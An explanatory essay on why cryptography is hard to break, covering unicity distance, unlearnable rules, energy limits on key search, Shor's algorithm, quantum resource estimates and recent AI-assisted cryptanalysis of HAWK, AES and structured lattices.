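An ordinary cipher uses one short key for many long messages, so the encrypted text soon contains enough information to identify the key. Shannon called the amount of text required the *unicity distance*. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries $\log_2 26$, or about 4.7 bits, but English text carries only about 1.5 bits per letter because much of it is predictable. The other 3.2 bits help to rule out wrong keys. For a 128-bit key, the unicity distance is about

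$$\frac{128}{4.7 - 1.5} = 40 \text{ letters}.$$

We can check this by counting. There are about $2^{188}$ strings of 40 letters, of which about $2^{60}$ are plausible English, or one in $2^{128}$. If each wrong key turns the encrypted text into a random string, trying all $2^{128}$ keys should produce about one plausible message by accident. With only 20 letters, about $2^{64}$ wrong keys would give plausible English, and nobody could tell which message was real. With 60 letters, the chance that any wrong key would do so is about 1 in $2^{64}$. (The sum assumes a cipher that turns letters into letters. Computers usually store each letter in 8 bits, which lowers the unicity distance to about 20 letters.)

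A reasoner with unlimited computation could therefore read almost any message longer than this by trying every key. It could never read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because each extra letter uses another 4.7 bits of key and reveals only 3.2 bits of information about the key.

### Patterns that no efficient learner can find

A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random key into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can reliably tell apart from random bits. Theorists have proved that any one-way function can be used to build such a generator.

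Suppose a program uses AES to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret 128-bit key, producing a billion bits. The program and key might take 8,000 bits to write down. Solomonoff's idealised reasoner would predict these data almost as well as someone who knew the program and key, since its total extra log loss would be at most about 8,000 bits. But if AES is as secure as people think, no feasible learner can find this short, exact description from the data, or predict the next bit noticeably better than by flipping a coin.

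In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to prove a similar limit on learning from labelled examples. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a 0 or a 1, but only someone with the private key can tell which was encrypted. Suppose an efficient learning program could study encrypted bits labelled with their true values, then guess the values of new ones better than chance. An eavesdropper could train it on bits he had encrypted himself, then use it to learn about other people's messages. So if the system is secure, no efficient program can learn the decryption rule, even though anyone with the private key can apply it with a short calculation.

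Kearns and Valiant showed that, if problems such as factoring are hard, logical formulas, simple machines with limited memory, and shallow networks of units resembling artificial neurons can all express rules that cannot be learned. This holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing and can give its answer in any form.

Without one-way functions, learning would be much easier. Impagliazzo notes that people in Pessiland, a hypothetical world without these functions, could learn to imitate an unknown program from its inputs and outputs in polynomial time on average. If they knew how a source produced its data, they could also compress the data almost to the source's entropy.

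Kearns and Valiant's theorem shows that some simple rules are unlearnable, but it does not show that the rules of biology or economics are among them. Nobody chose those rules to hide a key, and scientists have already learned many of them.

### The energy needed to try every key

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat,

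$$kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The table shows the minimum energy needed to try every key if each try erases just one bit.

| Key length | Minimum energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | $10^{18}$ joules | About 0.2% of the energy the world uses in a year |
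| 192 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{37}$ joules | About 1,500 years of the Sun's total output |
| 256 bits | $3 \times 10^{56}$ joules | More than $10^{22}$ years of the Sun's total output |

Landauer's limit alone therefore doesn't rule out trying every 128-bit key. But testing a key takes thousands of operations, and on real machines each uses far more energy than the minimum. Recent Bitcoin-mining machines, which are built for a similar kind of guessing, use roughly 10 trillionths of a joule per guess. At that rate, $2^{128}$ guesses would take more than five million years of the world's energy use.

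A reversible computer could in principle escape the limit, because it never erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be rearranged to work this way. A reversible computer would still need time to try the keys. Quantum search would reduce $2^{128}$ tries to about $2^{64}$ steps, which would take about 580 years at a billion steps a second.

Longer keys favour the defender. AES takes 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key gives the defender about 40% more work, while an attacker trying every key has to do more than $2^{128}$ times as much. An attacker who is cleverer than the defender still can't close this gap without a method that avoids trying every key.

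### How Shor's algorithm factors a number

In 1994, Peter Shor found a faster way to factor numbers, but it requires a quantum computer. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern.

To factor 21, we can take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 6. The sixth power leaves a remainder of 1, so $2^6 - 1$ is a multiple of 21. It also splits into two parts:

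$$2^6 - 1 = (2^3 - 1)(2^3 + 1) = 7 \times 9.$$

The largest number that divides both 21 and 7 is 7, and the largest that divides both 21 and 9 is 3, so the factors of 21 are 7 and 3. If the period is odd or the split gives nothing useful, we try the powers of another number.

An RSA-2048 key contains a 617-digit number, and its period can have almost as many digits. There is no known fast way to find the period on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can carry out the calculation on a combination of many powers at once. Measuring at this point would reveal only one random remainder, so the algorithm first applies the quantum Fourier transform. This makes most possible results cancel out and leaves those that carry information about the period. An ordinary computer then works out the period from the measured result.

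The same idea breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other public-key method in common use. The idea has no known application against AES, which lacks such a repeating pattern.

### How large a quantum computer would have to be

Nobody has built a quantum computer that could factor an RSA-2048 number, but estimates of how large it would need to be have fallen quickly. In 2019 the leading estimate was 20 million physical qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. A machine needs so many because each reliable, or *logical*, qubit is made of many unreliable physical ones, which are used together to correct errors.

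Craig Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) reduced this to under a million. It builds on a recent method that needs just over 1,000 logical qubits, instead of about 6,000 in the 2019 design. The method originally required 2 trillion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 3 billion in the older design, so Gidney also had to reduce that number.

Three estimates cover other kinds of hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes a machine whose qubits are individual atoms that it can rearrange. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, divide the work among several connected modules. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) describes a machine with superconducting "cat qubits", whose design makes one of the two main types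 of error very rare.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | About 67,000 or 102,000 | The larger machine does more work in parallel |
| Xue and Covey | About 500,000 | 16% slower than a single large module |
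| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | About 23,000 | 3.14 days, if the rarer error never occurs |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because they assume different machines and error rates. For example, the cat-qubit estimate rises to about 45,000 under less favourable assumptions. Still, much of the fall in the estimates since 2019 came from better algorithms and error correction, which have brought the attack closer even though no one has built the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper published in November 2026 used AI to make the attack even more efficient.

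### Unproved assumptions and new attacks

Nobody has proved that any function is one-way, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. People trust a cipher or a public-key system mainly because experts have tried to break it and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how well people have searched, as it does for Hoel's argument that undiscovered shortcuts probably don't exist.

SIKE, a public-key system designed to resist quantum computers, shows that a system can look secure only because no one has found the right attack. It reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an ordinary computer in about an hour. They used extra information that SIKE's users had to publish and a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had not thought to apply.

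AI systems have started to find attacks too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in the field. The model discovered a symmetry in the scheme that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

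The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling HAWK's keys would restore its security. But longer keys would spoil HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that HAWK is no longer under consideration. In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found it concerning that the attack, which combined well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

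The same model made much less progress against AES. It made the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds instead of 10, between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack still needs about $2^{89}$ operations and $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody could carry it out. At first the model kept concluding that no improvement was possible, and it succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Developing the attack took a week, and two people then spent nearly a month checking it.

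*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses 191 tasks to measure how well language models can attack cryptography. The models found a new attack on a cipher called SpoC and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. In *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) called the results early but worth watching. The AI company MiniMax claimed in November 2026 that its unreleased model had broken several former NIST candidates, including one whose secret key it recovered in about six seconds. Some of its other attacks exploited programming mistakes rather than flaws in the mathematics.

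Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography's Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that the engineer Steve Weis factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number in September 2026, with Claude's help and up to 2,048 graphics processors. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, by the standard formula for the best known method on ordinary computers.

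### A faster attack that nobody could run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on a family of problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards designed to replace RSA and elliptic curves. These problems involve *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Both standards use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but gives attackers more to exploit.

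According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, the attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time for large enough inputs. Such an attack can still be useless at practical sizes. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old attack takes $2^{n/5}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{(\log_2 n)^3}$. At $n = 1024$, the old attack takes about $2^{205}$ steps and the new one takes $2^{1000}$.

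| $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{205}$ steps | $2^{1,000}$ steps |
| 1,048,576 | $2^{209,715}$ steps | $2^{8,000}$ steps |

The new attack is far better for the large problem but far worse for the small one. The real attack has a similar weakness. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that it would need far more than $2^{1,000}$ operations even against the weakest versions of the new standards. He adds that a computer had checked the proofs, but only AI models had checked that the formal statements matched the papers.

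CIRG expects people to improve the attack but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on these systems for ordinary computers, and none at all on lattices without the extra structure. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised confidence in unstructured ones.

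### How far to trust the hardness

Green expects ordinary ciphers such as AES to resist attack better than public-key systems. A cipher's designers can make it as messy as they like, as long as someone with the key can undo each step. A public-key system needs a mathematical problem that only the holder of the private key can easily reverse, and people have found only a few suitable problems. The structure that makes this possible may also help an attacker. The attacks on SIKE, HAWK and structured lattices all exploited structure of this kind, while the best AI attack on AES fell far short of breaking the full cipher.

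If someone broke every public-key system but ordinary ciphers still worked, we would appear to live in Minicrypt. People could still keep secrets by sharing keys in advance, so the burglar outside the 40-digit safe would be no better off.

Failed AI attacks can also be evidence that a scheme is secure. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan says that trust in cryptography would increase only if people with the most powerful tools tried to break it. A scheme that survives a long search by a capable AI deserves more confidence than one that only a few specialists have examined. The evidence is weaker if the AI stops early, as Mythos at first did with AES.

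CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two schemes each had a 5% chance of failing over the next 20 years, and the failures were independent, there would be a 0.25% chance of both failing. A general method for attacking public-key systems would make the failures less independent and the combination less safe.

Real cryptographic systems usually fail because of faulty software or stolen keys rather than broken mathematics. *Complexity no Bar to AI* therefore ranks the difficulty of factoring among the least important influences on a system's security.
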